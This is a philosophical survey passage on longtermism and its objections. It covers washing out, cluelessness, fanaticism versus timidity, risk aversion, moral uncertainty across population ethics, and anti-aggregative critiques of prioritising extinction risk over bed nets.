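Work on survival and work on improving what follows can also compete for the same money. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill calls these two aims Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving means avoiding near-term catastrophes that would leave the future with almost no value, and Flourishing means improving the future we get if we avoid them.

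MacAskill illustrates the difference with numbers close to his own views. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that the future after survival would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

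A future that achieves only 10% of its possible value need not be bad. MacAskill thinks a world like ours without its worst flaws could be wonderful and still fall far short of what is possible. People who see no value in extra lives can also care about Flourishing, since the same number of people may live well or badly.

The comparison, however, measures the size of each problem, not how much good the next donation would do. Suppose $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. On MacAskill's numbers, spending it on Flourishing would do as much good if it raised the expected quality of the future from 10% to 10.000125%. Nobody could measure so small a change or be sure it was an improvement. MacAskill considers doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. He suggests preventing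 small groups from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values and deciding carefully about the rights of digital beings. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* doubts that we can foresee the results of such efforts. For example, a space treaty signed now might prevent a better one that a superintelligence could help write later.

Reducing the risk of extinction can sometimes make the future worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which terrorists will soon be able to make weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times, because it would be more authoritarian and less diverse. The expected value of the future is therefore 95% of what it could be worth with the government, compared with 99% without it. Bostrom's rule of maximising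 the chance of an OK outcome still favours the government. The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or about equally good, but the paper argues that this is unlikely. For instance, groups with different values might divide up space, so that only part of it went to anything worthwhile.

### Effects that wash out

Even someone who knew what would make the future better might doubt that anything done now could still matter in a million years. Greaves and MacAskill's answer to this doubt, known as the washing-out hypothesis, was that some states of the world, such as extinction, persist. *Beyond Existential Risk* extends this answer to institutions and values, arguing that at least some of them are as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. For example, if settlers could easily defend a star system once they held it, the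 first division of space might last indefinitely. A dictator with only ten years in power could use that time to secure another 20, and then use advanced AI to make the regime permanent.

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tests the objection with a model. He compares a way of helping people soon with an attempt to prevent extinction that has a small probability of determining whether humanity survives the next thousand years. In each later year, there is a probability r that some outside event will cancel the attempt's effect. Humanity might go extinct anyway, or, if it had already gone extinct, another civilisation might arise in its place.

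Tarsney considers two models of the future. In the *steady state* model, humanity stays on Earth, and each year of survival adds the same value. The expected benefit of preventing extinction is then proportional to 1/r, where r is the rate of cancelling events, so if these events are ten times rarer, the benefit is ten times as large. In the *cubic growth* model, humanity spreads through space, and the value of a year eventually grows with the cube of time. If we ignore the delay before settlement begins, the expected benefit is proportional to 1/r⁴, so making cancelling events ten times rarer multiplies it by 10,000.

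Thornley explains that Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly because this is unfavourable to longtermism, and that his assumptions about the speed of space travel and the number of future lives are too. Tarsney still thinks the case for longtermism looks robust if we simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible views about the world, the case depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. Growing uncertainty about distant effects is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, though it remains strong for those who reject such gambles.

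### Cluelessness

In Tarsney's model, an act that prevents extinction may stop mattering, but it never turns out to have been a mistake. Real acts can turn out to be mistakes. Saving two children from malaria will change who meets whom and who is born, and perhaps who starts a war centuries from now. Work on AI safety might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make dangerous systems easier to sell and so bring them sooner.

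When there is no more reason to expect a good distant effect than a bad one, the two possibilities plausibly cancel out. For example, a child's descendants might include a tyrant or a great doctor. Greaves uses the term *complex cluelessness* for the harder case, in which there are reasons to expect good effects and reasons to expect bad ones, but no principled way to weigh them.

Chappell doubts that cluelessness should stop anyone from acting. People can reasonably expect good government to be better for the future than nuclear war, even though they can imagine exceptions. He argues that someone unsure whether they are clueless or can make such predictions should act on the predictions, because being clueless would give them no reason to prefer either option.

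Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on the post, replies that this misses the strongest form of the problem. Suppose the donor can say only that the expected effect of her gift on the future lies somewhere between 5,000 lives lost and 10,000 saved, and that no point in this range is more reasonable than another. Giving is then neither better nor worse than doing nothing, but the two are not exactly equal. If they were, learning that the gift would save two more lives for certain would make giving better. Instead, the range would run from 4,998 lost to 10,002 saved, and giving would still be neither better nor worse. Chappell's argument works only if the donor can put more precise numbers on her uncertainty, or if the reasons on one side are strong enough to move the whole range above zero.

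This doesn't automatically favour the nets, because their distant effects are just as hard to foresee. To prefer them, the donor needs a reason to set aside the effects she cannot weigh and decide based on those she can. She would then be comparing the two children the nets would save with the 0.8 present lives her other gift can be expected to save.

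## Small probabilities, moral uncertainty and very large stakes

Even if the donor settles on a precise probability that her gift will save humanity, that probability is one in ten billion. The money will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, and the two children whom the nets would have saved will die. The gift has a higher expected value than the nets only because she multiplies a tiny chance by an enormous number of lives. Moral uncertainty can have the same effect. Someone may be nearly sure that it is no loss if future people never exist, but with so many lives at stake, the small chance that she is wrong may still determine her choice.

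### A thousand lives or a quintillion

Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the certain option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die for nothing, and it seems at least permissible to save them instead.

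Fanaticism is the view that, however small the chance of winning a gamble and however many lives a safe option would save, the gamble is better if its prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that doubts about fanaticism do not defeat their argument, partly because the alternatives to fanaticism are also hard to accept.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a thought experiment in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%, and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times larger and its probability only 0.1% smaller, which seems like an excellent deal. After 50,000 trades, the prize is a number of years written as a 1 followed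 by 50,000 zeros, but the chance of getting it is below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

There are three ways to respond:

- Accept that the last ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.
- Refuse one of the trades, which is the timidity that Wilkinson thinks absurd.
- Accept that each ticket is better than the one before, but deny that the last is better than the first. "Better than" is then not transitive, and a person might make all 50,000 trades and still want the first ticket back.

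### What timidity and fanaticism cost

The simplest way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good things can get. Suppose 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life come very close to that limit. One coin toss gives 10¹⁰ happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The second toss is worse, because the additional happy years add almost no value so close to the limit and the extra second of misery outweighs them.

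If the limit applies to the whole world, the importance of helping people here also depends on what happened elsewhere. Ending extreme poverty could be a trivial improvement if life in remote galaxies had gone very well long ago. The limit also doesn't rule out betting on long shots. Suppose a utopia has records of an equally happy past, but there is a slight chance that someone forged them. Its citizens can choose a benefit for everyone that arrives only if the records are true, or a benefit for a few people that arrives only if they are false. If the records are true, the world is already near the limit and the larger benefit adds almost nothing. The citizens may therefore do better to choose the smaller benefit, even though it probably won't arrive.

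Another way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But any outcome can be divided into many slightly different versions, each too unlikely to count. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule so that it ignores only the most extreme good and bad results of a gamble, except to break ties. The repaired rule still has a threshold, so a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one.

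Fanaticism also has problems. The St Petersburg gamble offers a one-half chance of 2 units of value, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8 and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, so the gamble is better than any outcome it can actually produce. If there are two separate St Petersburg gambles, a fanatic would rather have the second than whatever the first produces. Yet the second gamble cannot be better than the first, because the two are exactly alike beforehand.

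Fanatics also have to prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a utopia, but if they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for a way to create infinite value.

### Wilkinson's defence

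Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that a tiny chance of a large enough good can be better than a modest good that is certain. In his example, someone with $2,000 can prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. Funding the research has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. He concludes that the research is the better option even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, though he admits that he finds this counterintuitive.

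He distrusts the intuition because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

His own arguments do not assume that people should maximise expected value. One uses a principle he calls Scale Independence, on which multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change which option is better. A critic might believe that no prize could make a one-in-a-trillion chance better than saving 1,000 people for certain. If some prize would make that chance better than saving one person, then by Scale Independence a prize 1,000 times larger would make it better than saving 1,000 people, which the critic denies. If no prize would, then a one-in-a-trillion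 chance of even the largest prize is no better than the smallest sure benefit. There must then be two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

The critic could give up Scale Independence and say that people should be more cautious as the stakes rise. Wilkinson answers that this makes sense for money, since a person's tenth million does them less good than their first, but that each life saved is worth as much as the one before.

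He calls another argument the Indology Objection, after the study of India's history. As in his argument from separability, great uncertainty about some unrelated matter can make a long shot more likely than a sure benefit to bring total value up to any given level. Suppose a critic of fanaticism is uncertain in this way about how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. She then has to judge the long shot better, but she knows that if she spent years on archaeology and learned the truth, she would no longer think so, whatever the truth was.

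Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither this argument nor the one about remote galaxies persuasive, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism. In the case of the two St Petersburg gambles, for example, a fanatic knows that she would prefer the second gamble whatever she learned about the first, but she cannot prefer it now. If both sides have to accept this kind of inconsistency, it cannot count decisively against either.

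### How small the probabilities are

Greaves and MacAskill's other reply is that protecting the future may not require fanaticism at all. The table compares the probabilities in their examples.

| Choice | Probability at stake |
|---|---|
| Spending $1 billion on AI safety | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles (risk of death) | 1 in 1 million |
| Wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive (reduction in risk) | About 1 in 1 billion |
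| The donor's gift of $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| The quintillion-life gamble | 1 in 1 trillion |

A government with $1 billion to spend has a chance of making a difference that is ten times the risk on a 35-mile ride, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet on such a ride. The donor's chance is a tenth of the chance that a seat belt makes a difference on a one-mile drive, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that this small chance may not be why people wear seat belts on short trips. They think the probabilities may be too small for an individual to act on, but not for a society.

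Under a rule that ignored chances below one in a billion, a donor giving $10,000 should buy nets, but a government spending $1 billion should fund AI safety. That division is awkward, because 100,000 such donors together give $1 billion. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism.

The comparison with cycling has a different weakness. The risk to cyclists comes from accident records, whereas Greaves and MacAskill got one in 100,000 by multiplying two of their own estimates. Someone can be willing to act on a chance of one in 100,000 and still doubt that the figure is right.

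### Risk aversion on both sides

Greaves and MacAskill argue that caution about gambling with lives strengthens the case for protecting the future, because that work reduces the risk of catastrophe. People who dislike such gambles may instead expect caution to favour malaria nets.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk shows how risk aversion can make preventing extinction more valuable compared with a sure benefit. The theory starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. In expected value, the weight is the chance itself. A risk-averse person uses a smaller weight, such as the chance squared, so an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.25. If extinction is the worst outcome and survival has a 90% chance, survival gets a weight of 0.81. Raising the chance to 91%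 raises the weight by about 0.018, which is 1.8 times the increase in probability.

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak shows that attitudes to risk can affect the choice between a charity that certainly does a little good and one that might do a great deal. They can also justify dividing money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. But Buchak's theory does not avoid fanaticism. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, it still gives a tiny chance some weight, so a large enough prize can make up for the low probability.

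The case changes if some futures are worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines four possible futures. A gift to a "Happy Future Fund" lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other three in proportion. The table measures value in years of life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure. Its last two columns show how much each future adds to or subtracts from the gift's value, first by expected value and then with squared probabilities as weights.

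| Future | Value | Chance before the gift | Expected value | Squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | +1 billion | +20,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | +1 million | +2 million |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10 million | −20 million |

By expected value, the gift does a great deal of good. With squared weights, the small increase in the chance of a miserable future outweighs everything else. Doing nothing would then be better than making the gift, and giving to a "Quiet End Foundation" that works towards a painless end to humanity would be better still.

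Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermists' view of value, or with judging acts only by their results, but he takes no side. In the published version, he argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule, partly because a choice affecting many people should reflect their attitudes to risk and give more weight to the cautious. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) disputes the need to consider other people's attitudes at all, and adds that our choices affect who will exist and so which attitudes there will be to consider. It argues that even a very cautious person should not work to hasten extinction.

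The reversal depends on the gift making a miserable future more likely. Work that prevented a permanent tyranny would make such a future less likely, and squared weights would then strongly favour that work. Risk aversion therefore gives the donor a reason to care about which future she is making more probable, but it is not in itself a reason to buy nets.

### One per cent credence in the total view

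Now suppose the donor is sure of the facts but unsure about morality. Her credence is 99% in the person-affecting view and 1% in the total view. Some philosophers think she should treat this like any other uncertainty and multiply each option's value under each theory by her credence in that theory.

If 100 trillion lives are to come, the total view implies that extinction would destroy all of them as well as the eight billion present ones. For a donor with 1% credence in that view, the future lives count as a trillion, which is 125 times the number of people alive today. Her gift to reduce extinction risk is then worth 100.8 lives (0.8 present lives plus 1% of 10,000 future ones), compared with two for the nets. She would have to be about 99.99% sure that the total view was false for the nets to do more good. In this calculation, 1% credence in the total view has the same effect as a firm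 belief that each future life counts for a hundredth of a present one.

Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord gave a general account of this effect in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017). They showed that as the number of lives at stake grows, weighing theories by expected value pushes people towards the options favoured by the total view and critical-level views, even if they have little confidence in those theories. Under both, the value at stake grows in proportion to the number of extra people, whereas under the average view even a trillion extra people with a well-being of 8 cannot raise the average above 8. Someone almost certain that the Repugnant Conclusion is false might therefore have to act as if it were true.

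However, large numbers do not always favour survival. If a person gives equal credence to the total view and to a critical-level view with its level at 7, the two combine into a view with a critical level of 3.5, so a future full of people with a well-being of 3 counts as bad. Negative utilitarianism can outweigh the total view in the same way. The invented future in which a tenth of all lives are terrible scored −500 on that view and +400 on the total view. If the future were large enough, someone with a 1% credence in each view would conclude that humanity's survival was bad.

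### No common scale

The sum of 100.8 lives assumes that saving a life has the same value under both theories. Neither theory specifies how its values compare with the other's, though the assumption seems natural because saving present people is good under both. The comparison is harder when theories have less in common. If one theory is concerned only with well-being and the other mainly with duties, it is unclear how many saved lives equal one broken promise.

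One solution is to adjust each theory's scale so that the gap between its best and worst options is always 1. The preference for nets then has a weight of 0.99 and the preference for preventing extinction has a weight of 0.01, so the method favors nets whether the future holds 10¹⁴ lives or 10²⁴. But this method treats every choice as equally important under every theory, although believers in the total view think far more is at stake in extinction than in most other choices. Adding a terrible option that nobody would choose can also change the relative weight of the theories.

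Beckstead and Thomas show that a donor can end up fanatical even if nobody knows the exchange rate between moral theories. They assume that she maximises expected utility, as does each theory she takes seriously. They also assume that if one option is at least as good as another under all these theories and better under some, she prefers it. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her own scale of value must be a weighted sum of the theories' scales, with a positive weight for each. If one theory puts no limit on value, her scale has no limit either.

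A low exchange rate therefore only raises the number of future lives needed to outweigh present ones. Suppose the donor has 1% credence in the total view and also divides its values by a million. A future of 10¹⁴ lives then counts for a million present lives, far fewer than the eight billion people alive. But a future of 10²⁴ lives counts for 10¹⁶, more than a million times the number of people alive. Beckstead and Thomas say that one could reasonably take this result as an objection to using expected utility to handle moral uncertainty.

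### Giving each theory a share

The simplest alternative is to act on whichever theory one finds most credible, a rule known as "My Favourite Theory". Beckstead and Thomas note that this rule avoids the takeover. However, it lets a theory with 51% credence determine the decision completely, while a theory with 49% has no influence.

In 2009, Bostrom proposed a moral parliament, an idea he developed with Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. With 1% credence, the total view would have one seat in 100. If the delegates simply voted on the donor's gift, all the money would go to nets. Bostrom therefore suggested that they negotiate as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, which gives the majority a reason to make deals with small groups.

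Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have modelled such negotiations using the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. A theory's gain from a deal is how much better the deal is, by that theory's standards, than the outcome if talks fail. The solution is the deal that maximises the product of the theories' gains. Each gain can first be raised to the power of one's credence in that theory, so that theories with higher credence have more influence. If each theory values only spending on its own cause, and neither cause gets any money when talks fail, each cause receives a share of the budget equal to the credence in its theory. Multiplying the number of future lives by a billion does not change the solution, because it multiplies the product by the same factor for every possible deal. But if the person-affecting view has majority credence and can take the whole budget when talks fail, the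 total view has nothing to offer in exchange for a share.

A donor can also skip the negotiations and divide her budget among moral outlooks. Karnofsky has defended a form of this as a policy for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Worldview diversification, as he calls it, involves putting substantial resources behind each outlook the foundation finds highly plausible. The table shows what share of the donor's money these methods would leave for nets if 10¹⁴ lives are to come.

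| Method | 1% credence in the total view | 60% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with lives on one scale | 0% | 0% |
| Favourite theory | 100% | 0% |
| Parliament with majority voting and no deals | 100% | 0% |
| Bargaining, with no money for either side if talks fail | 99% | 40% |
| Division by credence | 99% | 40% |
| Equal division between the two views | 50% | 50% |

Money spent on reducing extinction risk also helps present people, who would die in an extinction too. If 99% of the budget goes to nets, the remaining $100 has an expected value of 100 future lives. On the total view, however, that is only 1% of what the budget could have achieved, and anyone who holds this view will regard the other 99% as a terrible loss. Dividing the budget is easiest to justify for someone who doubts that the theories share a common scale, because she cannot say how large that loss is.

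Some decisions cannot be divided. A government either signs a treaty or does not, and humanity cannot build superintelligence for 99% of its people and wait for the sake of the rest. In a moral parliament, delegates for the total view could give up their votes on hospitals and pensions in return for support on the few decisions that affect extinction most. Delegates for present people would have little reason to refuse if those decisions did their side no harm, but they may care about the same decisions. Bostrom, whose 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence considers only the people now alive, has suggested that their perspective could be one caucus in a moral parliament. If waiting for safer superintelligence meant that many of them died of diseases it could have cured, that caucus would demand large concessions in return for its votes.

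## What is owed to present people when the future is larger

If the donor concludes that her $10,000 would do more good spent on AI safety than on nets, she may still ask whether she ought to spend it that way. Under ordinary morality, people may favour their families and need not give away everything they own. It is unclear how far these permissions hold when 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ lives are at stake. It is also unclear whether the two children have a claim on her that no number of tiny benefits to other people can outweigh.

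### From "better" to "ought"

Greaves and MacAskill call their thesis about duty *deontic strong longtermism*. Like its axiological counterpart, it concerns the most important decisions people face today and has two clauses:

- (i) People ought to pick an option that comes close to being the best for the far future.
- (ii) The option they pick ought to do much more good in the far future than in the near future.

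They derive it from what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument, which relies on two ideas from ordinary morality. A side-constraint is a rule against certain acts, such as torture, even when they would do good. A prerogative is a permission to give one's own life and family extra weight. The argument has two premises:

1. When a great deal of good is at stake, there are no serious side-constraints and the prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
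2. The most important decisions today meet all these conditions.

People facing these decisions therefore ought to choose a near-best option. According to axiological strong longtermism, any such option is also near-best for the far future and does most of its good there.

The first premise requires only that minor rules and permissions give way when enough is at stake. In wartime, for example, people plausibly lose their usual permission to buy luxuries, to live with their families and even to avoid serious danger. Someone who accepts the premise can still believe in absolute rules, such as that parents may always save their own child. Kant rejected even this limited premise, since he thought it wrong to lie to save a friend's life. Critics commonly object that he ignored how much was at stake.

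The second premise is easiest to accept for someone like the donor, who has already decided to give the money away, because changing charities requires little sacrifice from her and violates nobody's rights. Greaves and MacAskill defend the claim about high stakes "at least" for their two larger estimates of the future population, so readers who expect only 10¹⁴ future lives have less reason to accept it.

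The premise is harder to defend when we are deciding how much to give in total. Greaves and MacAskill answer that even if there is an absolute limit to what morality can require, rich societies are nowhere near it. That may be true, but the rich are not the only people who would lose out. Utilitarianism seems to put the long-term future ahead of helping people in extreme poverty, although, as Mogensen points out in *Moral demands and the far future*, philosophers have long assumed that it directs the rich to help them. The poor would then lose that help.

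Greaves and MacAskill also consider whether their argument could justify atrocities, such as the Reign of Terror if the French Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run. They reply that rules against such acts are plausibly absolute or close to it, and that some other option can almost always achieve a similar amount of good without breaking them. France, for example, could have become a democracy without the Terror. The second reply depends on whether such an option actually exists, however, and people who commit atrocities for a cause usually believe that they have no alternative.

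### Jones and the World Cup

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the idea that high stakes override other moral considerations. He was answering an earlier version of the argument, but his counterexample, which comes from Scanlon, also applies to the current first premise. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many philosophers think we ought to free him no matter how many people are watching.

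Mogensen argues that, with enough viewers, it would nevertheless be better to leave Jones where he is. Relieving many people of slightly milder pain is better than relieving Jones, relieving even more people of still milder pain is better again, and so on down to the annoyance of missing the match. Since "better than" is transitive, sparing enough viewers that annoyance is better than freeing Jones. If Mogensen is right, there are cases where we ought to choose the worse outcome however high the stakes, even though no side-constraint or personal sacrifice is involved.

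The same steps might seem to prove that we ought to leave Jones to suffer. Mogensen replies that "ought to do X rather than Y" is not transitive. He borrows an example in which a runaway train is heading for five people. We ought to turn it towards one man, killing him, rather than let it kill the five. We also ought to let it kill the five rather than stop it by pushing the man into its path, which would leave him with a life barely worth living. Yet if our only options were to turn the train towards him or push him into its path, we would have no duty to turn it, since he would rather live.

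Mogensen thinks the more important obstacle is the non-identity problem. In a case like Parfit's example of Clare, Hiroko can conceive now and have a child who will be born blind, or wait a year and have a sighted one. Mogensen assumes that the sighted child's life would go better, so it would be better to wait, but he doubts that she has to. She may have the blind child rather than no child, and no child rather than the sighted one, so we need a reason why she may not have the blind child rather than the sighted one. He examines several possible reasons and finds none satisfactory. If she may choose as she likes once, she may presumably do so any number of times, however much well-being is at stake in total. It would then also be optional to improve the lives of a future population when our choice determines who its members are.

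Greaves and MacAskill reply that this would excuse governments from fighting climate change, since most of the expected damage will affect people whose identities depend on the policy. The reply is strong because hardly anyone thinks climate policy is merely a matter of generosity. Mogensen's argument might still apply to extinction, since a duty to give later people good lives does not obviously include a duty to ensure that later people exist.

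### Ten patients and a hundred million strangers

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) sets aside the non-identity problem and assumes that future people have the same kind of claim to help as anyone else. She objects to *aggregation*, which means adding up many people's smaller claims so that together they outweigh one person's larger claim.

Suppose an unconscious man lies on a railway track, and a bystander can save him by stopping a train, which would make all the passengers slightly late. Surely she must stop it, however many passengers there are. Critics of aggregation give two reasons for this verdict. Nobody suffers the sum of the delays, so no passenger has a complaint that matches the man's. It also seems disrespectful to weigh his life against other people's lateness.

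To apply this to longtermism, Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay to treat ten patients or fund AI security research. The patients will certainly die without treatment and will almost certainly live if they get it. The research concerns a country of 100 million people, which faces a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Arthur's donation would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment would.

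Arthur can assess these people's claims *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex post*, by the pattern of outcomes. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* illustrates the difference with another case, in which a disease will kill exactly one of a million people, though nobody knows which. A pill would prevent the death but make everyone nauseous, and for each person the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of dying. The pill is therefore bad for everyone *ex ante*. *Ex post*, however, someone will die without it, and that person's claim is far stronger than any claim to avoid nausea.

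For Arthur, each patient gains a near certainty of survival *ex ante*, while each member of the public gains one chance in two million, so a patient's claim is about two million times as strong.

The research would save 50 people on average, but that does not make the *ex post* comparison favour it. The catastrophe will kill either everyone or no one, so the research would not save 50 people in any outcome. Arthur has to consider 100 million possible deaths and discount each to one two-millionth, the amount by which the research lowers its probability. He could expect about 50 more people to die without the research only if each person faced a separate risk.

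The table compares two kinds of theory. Fully non-aggregative theories compare claims one at a time. Partially aggregative theories allow smaller claims to add up if they are strong enough to be "relevant" to the larger one, so that, for example, saving ten people from paralysis may outweigh saving one from death.

| How Arthur judges the claims | Claims of the public | No aggregation | Partial aggregation |
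|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex ante* | 100 million, each one two-millionth as strong as a patient's | Patients | Patients |
| *Ex post*, one catastrophe for everyone | 100 million, each one two-millionth as strong as a patient's | Patients | Patients |
| *Ex post*, a separate risk for each person | About 50, each about as strong as a patient's | Research | Research |

(The bottom row assumes that even theories without aggregation favour the larger group when the individual claims are equally strong, as many of their defenders believe.)

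Partial aggregation favours the patients in the first two rows only if a tiny chance of survival is irrelevant when compared with a near certainty of survival. Curran tests this by asking what a person may refuse to sacrifice. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road. He ought to cross to help, despite a very small risk that a car will kill him. Since he may not put his own tiny risk ahead of the child's large one, Curran concludes that many people's tiny risks should not add up against it either.

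One could avoid this result by deciding which claims are relevant before discounting them for improbability. The 100 million claims would then count, because they too are claims to avoid death, and together they would outweigh the patients' claims. Curran responds with an example in which a flight path crosses an island where one person lives. The route would save many passengers time but create a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the islander. If a claim to avoid death always excluded claims to convenience, however unlikely the death, nobody could ever approve the route.

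Her test also suggests a limit to the objection. Few people would blame Harry for staying put if crossing the road carried a one-in-20 risk of death. If a government programme could lower the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, everyone's chance of survival would rise by one in 20, and a theory with partial aggregation could plausibly add their claims together. Curran thinks such cases are rare because we have so little control over the far future, whether the risks are high or low. This claim about our present abilities is more plausible for a single donation than for the combined efforts of several governments.

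Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, identifies another conflict that does not involve small probabilities. Someone might have to choose between meeting the strongest individual claim today and supporting a reliable scheme that will give a vast number of later people a small benefit each. On an anti-aggregative view, helping a dying patient would then take priority even over leaving money in trust, which Curran considers one of the surer ways to help future people, if the money helped each future person only slightly.

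### Votes, emissions and volcanoes

Greaves and MacAskill anticipated this objection and replied that it would also rule out some familiar duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects. The same is true of someone deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce their carbon emissions. In at least some of these cases people clearly have a duty to act, and the most natural explanation is that the small benefits add up.

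If a theory compared claims one at a time, it would have the awkward result that no one would be required to vote. Suppose a vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth an extra year of life to each of 50 million citizens. In expectation, the vote gives each citizen about three seconds of life, or five years in total. But if voting takes half an hour, the voter loses more than any other individual gains.

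Partial aggregation may avoid this result. Its defenders object to adding up small claims mainly when they compete with someone's far more serious claim, and half an hour at a polling station is not a serious loss. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. A person might have a duty to vote on an ordinary day, but not if voting meant leaving ten people to drown.

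Emissions are a less convincing example. A single household's emissions affect each person only slightly, but a government deciding on climate policy can be almost certain that warming will kill some people. *Ex post*, those people have strong claims, so a critic of aggregation can demand climate policy and still reject Arthur's research. Emitting carbon also imposes a risk on others, which may be harder to justify than not protecting them from a risk that someone else created.

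Curran's chapter has a better test, a volcano case that sets many small risks against one identified person. The volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in the city below. A government can fund an expensive engineering project to protect them, or use the same money to save Donald, who will otherwise die of an illness. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, and it seems obvious that the government may choose it. But the residents' risks are linked in the same way as those in Arthur's case, so the reasoning that favoured the ten patients now favours Donald.

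Curran offers two ways out. The first is for a government to judge a disaster-prevention programme as a whole instead of project by project. If each project has a one-in-2,000 chance of saving a city, 2,400 independent projects have a 70% chance of saving at least one, and 9,200 have a 99% chance. Arthur's research has a one-in-two-million chance of success, so it would take about 2.4 million comparable projects to reach even 70%. Curran admits that a 70% chance of saving lives is still weaker than Donald's near certainty, so comparing claims one at a time would favour Donald even though the programme seems clearly worthwhile. She also admits that a useless project could gain approval by joining a programme that is already justified.

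Her other answer concerns the source of the small probability. Engineers know how to design buildings that withstand earthquakes, and the benefit is uncertain only because nobody knows when an earthquake will come. Given enough time, the design will almost certainly save someone. Work on catastrophic risks may fail however long we wait, because we don't know whether the methods work. This answer is better, but it favors proven methods over unproven ones, whether they protect people in the near or far future. Clinics that can detect new diseases quickly would probably pass this test, even if they were funded mainly to prevent an extinction-level pandemic.

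Curran finds it hard to believe that a plausible moral theory would let the man on the track die, and just as hard to believe that it would forbid us to deal with catastrophic risks. She suggests that no consistent theory may be able to avoid both conclusions.

### Contractualism and malaria nets

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies similar reasoning to real charities, including the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes mosquito nets. Under Scanlon's contractualism, a donor who chose to fund AI safety instead would have to justify that choice to a parent whose child may die of malaria without a net.

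The essay's argument has three steps. First, preventing a few grave harms that would otherwise be certain takes priority over preventing any number of trivial ones. Second, contractualists should extend this to probabilities, so that a large reduction in one person's risk takes priority over tiny reductions in many people's. Third, bed nets reduce some people's risk of death far more than work to prevent extinction reduces anyone's.

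The argument depends mostly on its second step. In one example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying in the next hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation, while helping Amy would save only half a life, but Rethink Priorities thinks contractualists should probably help Amy.

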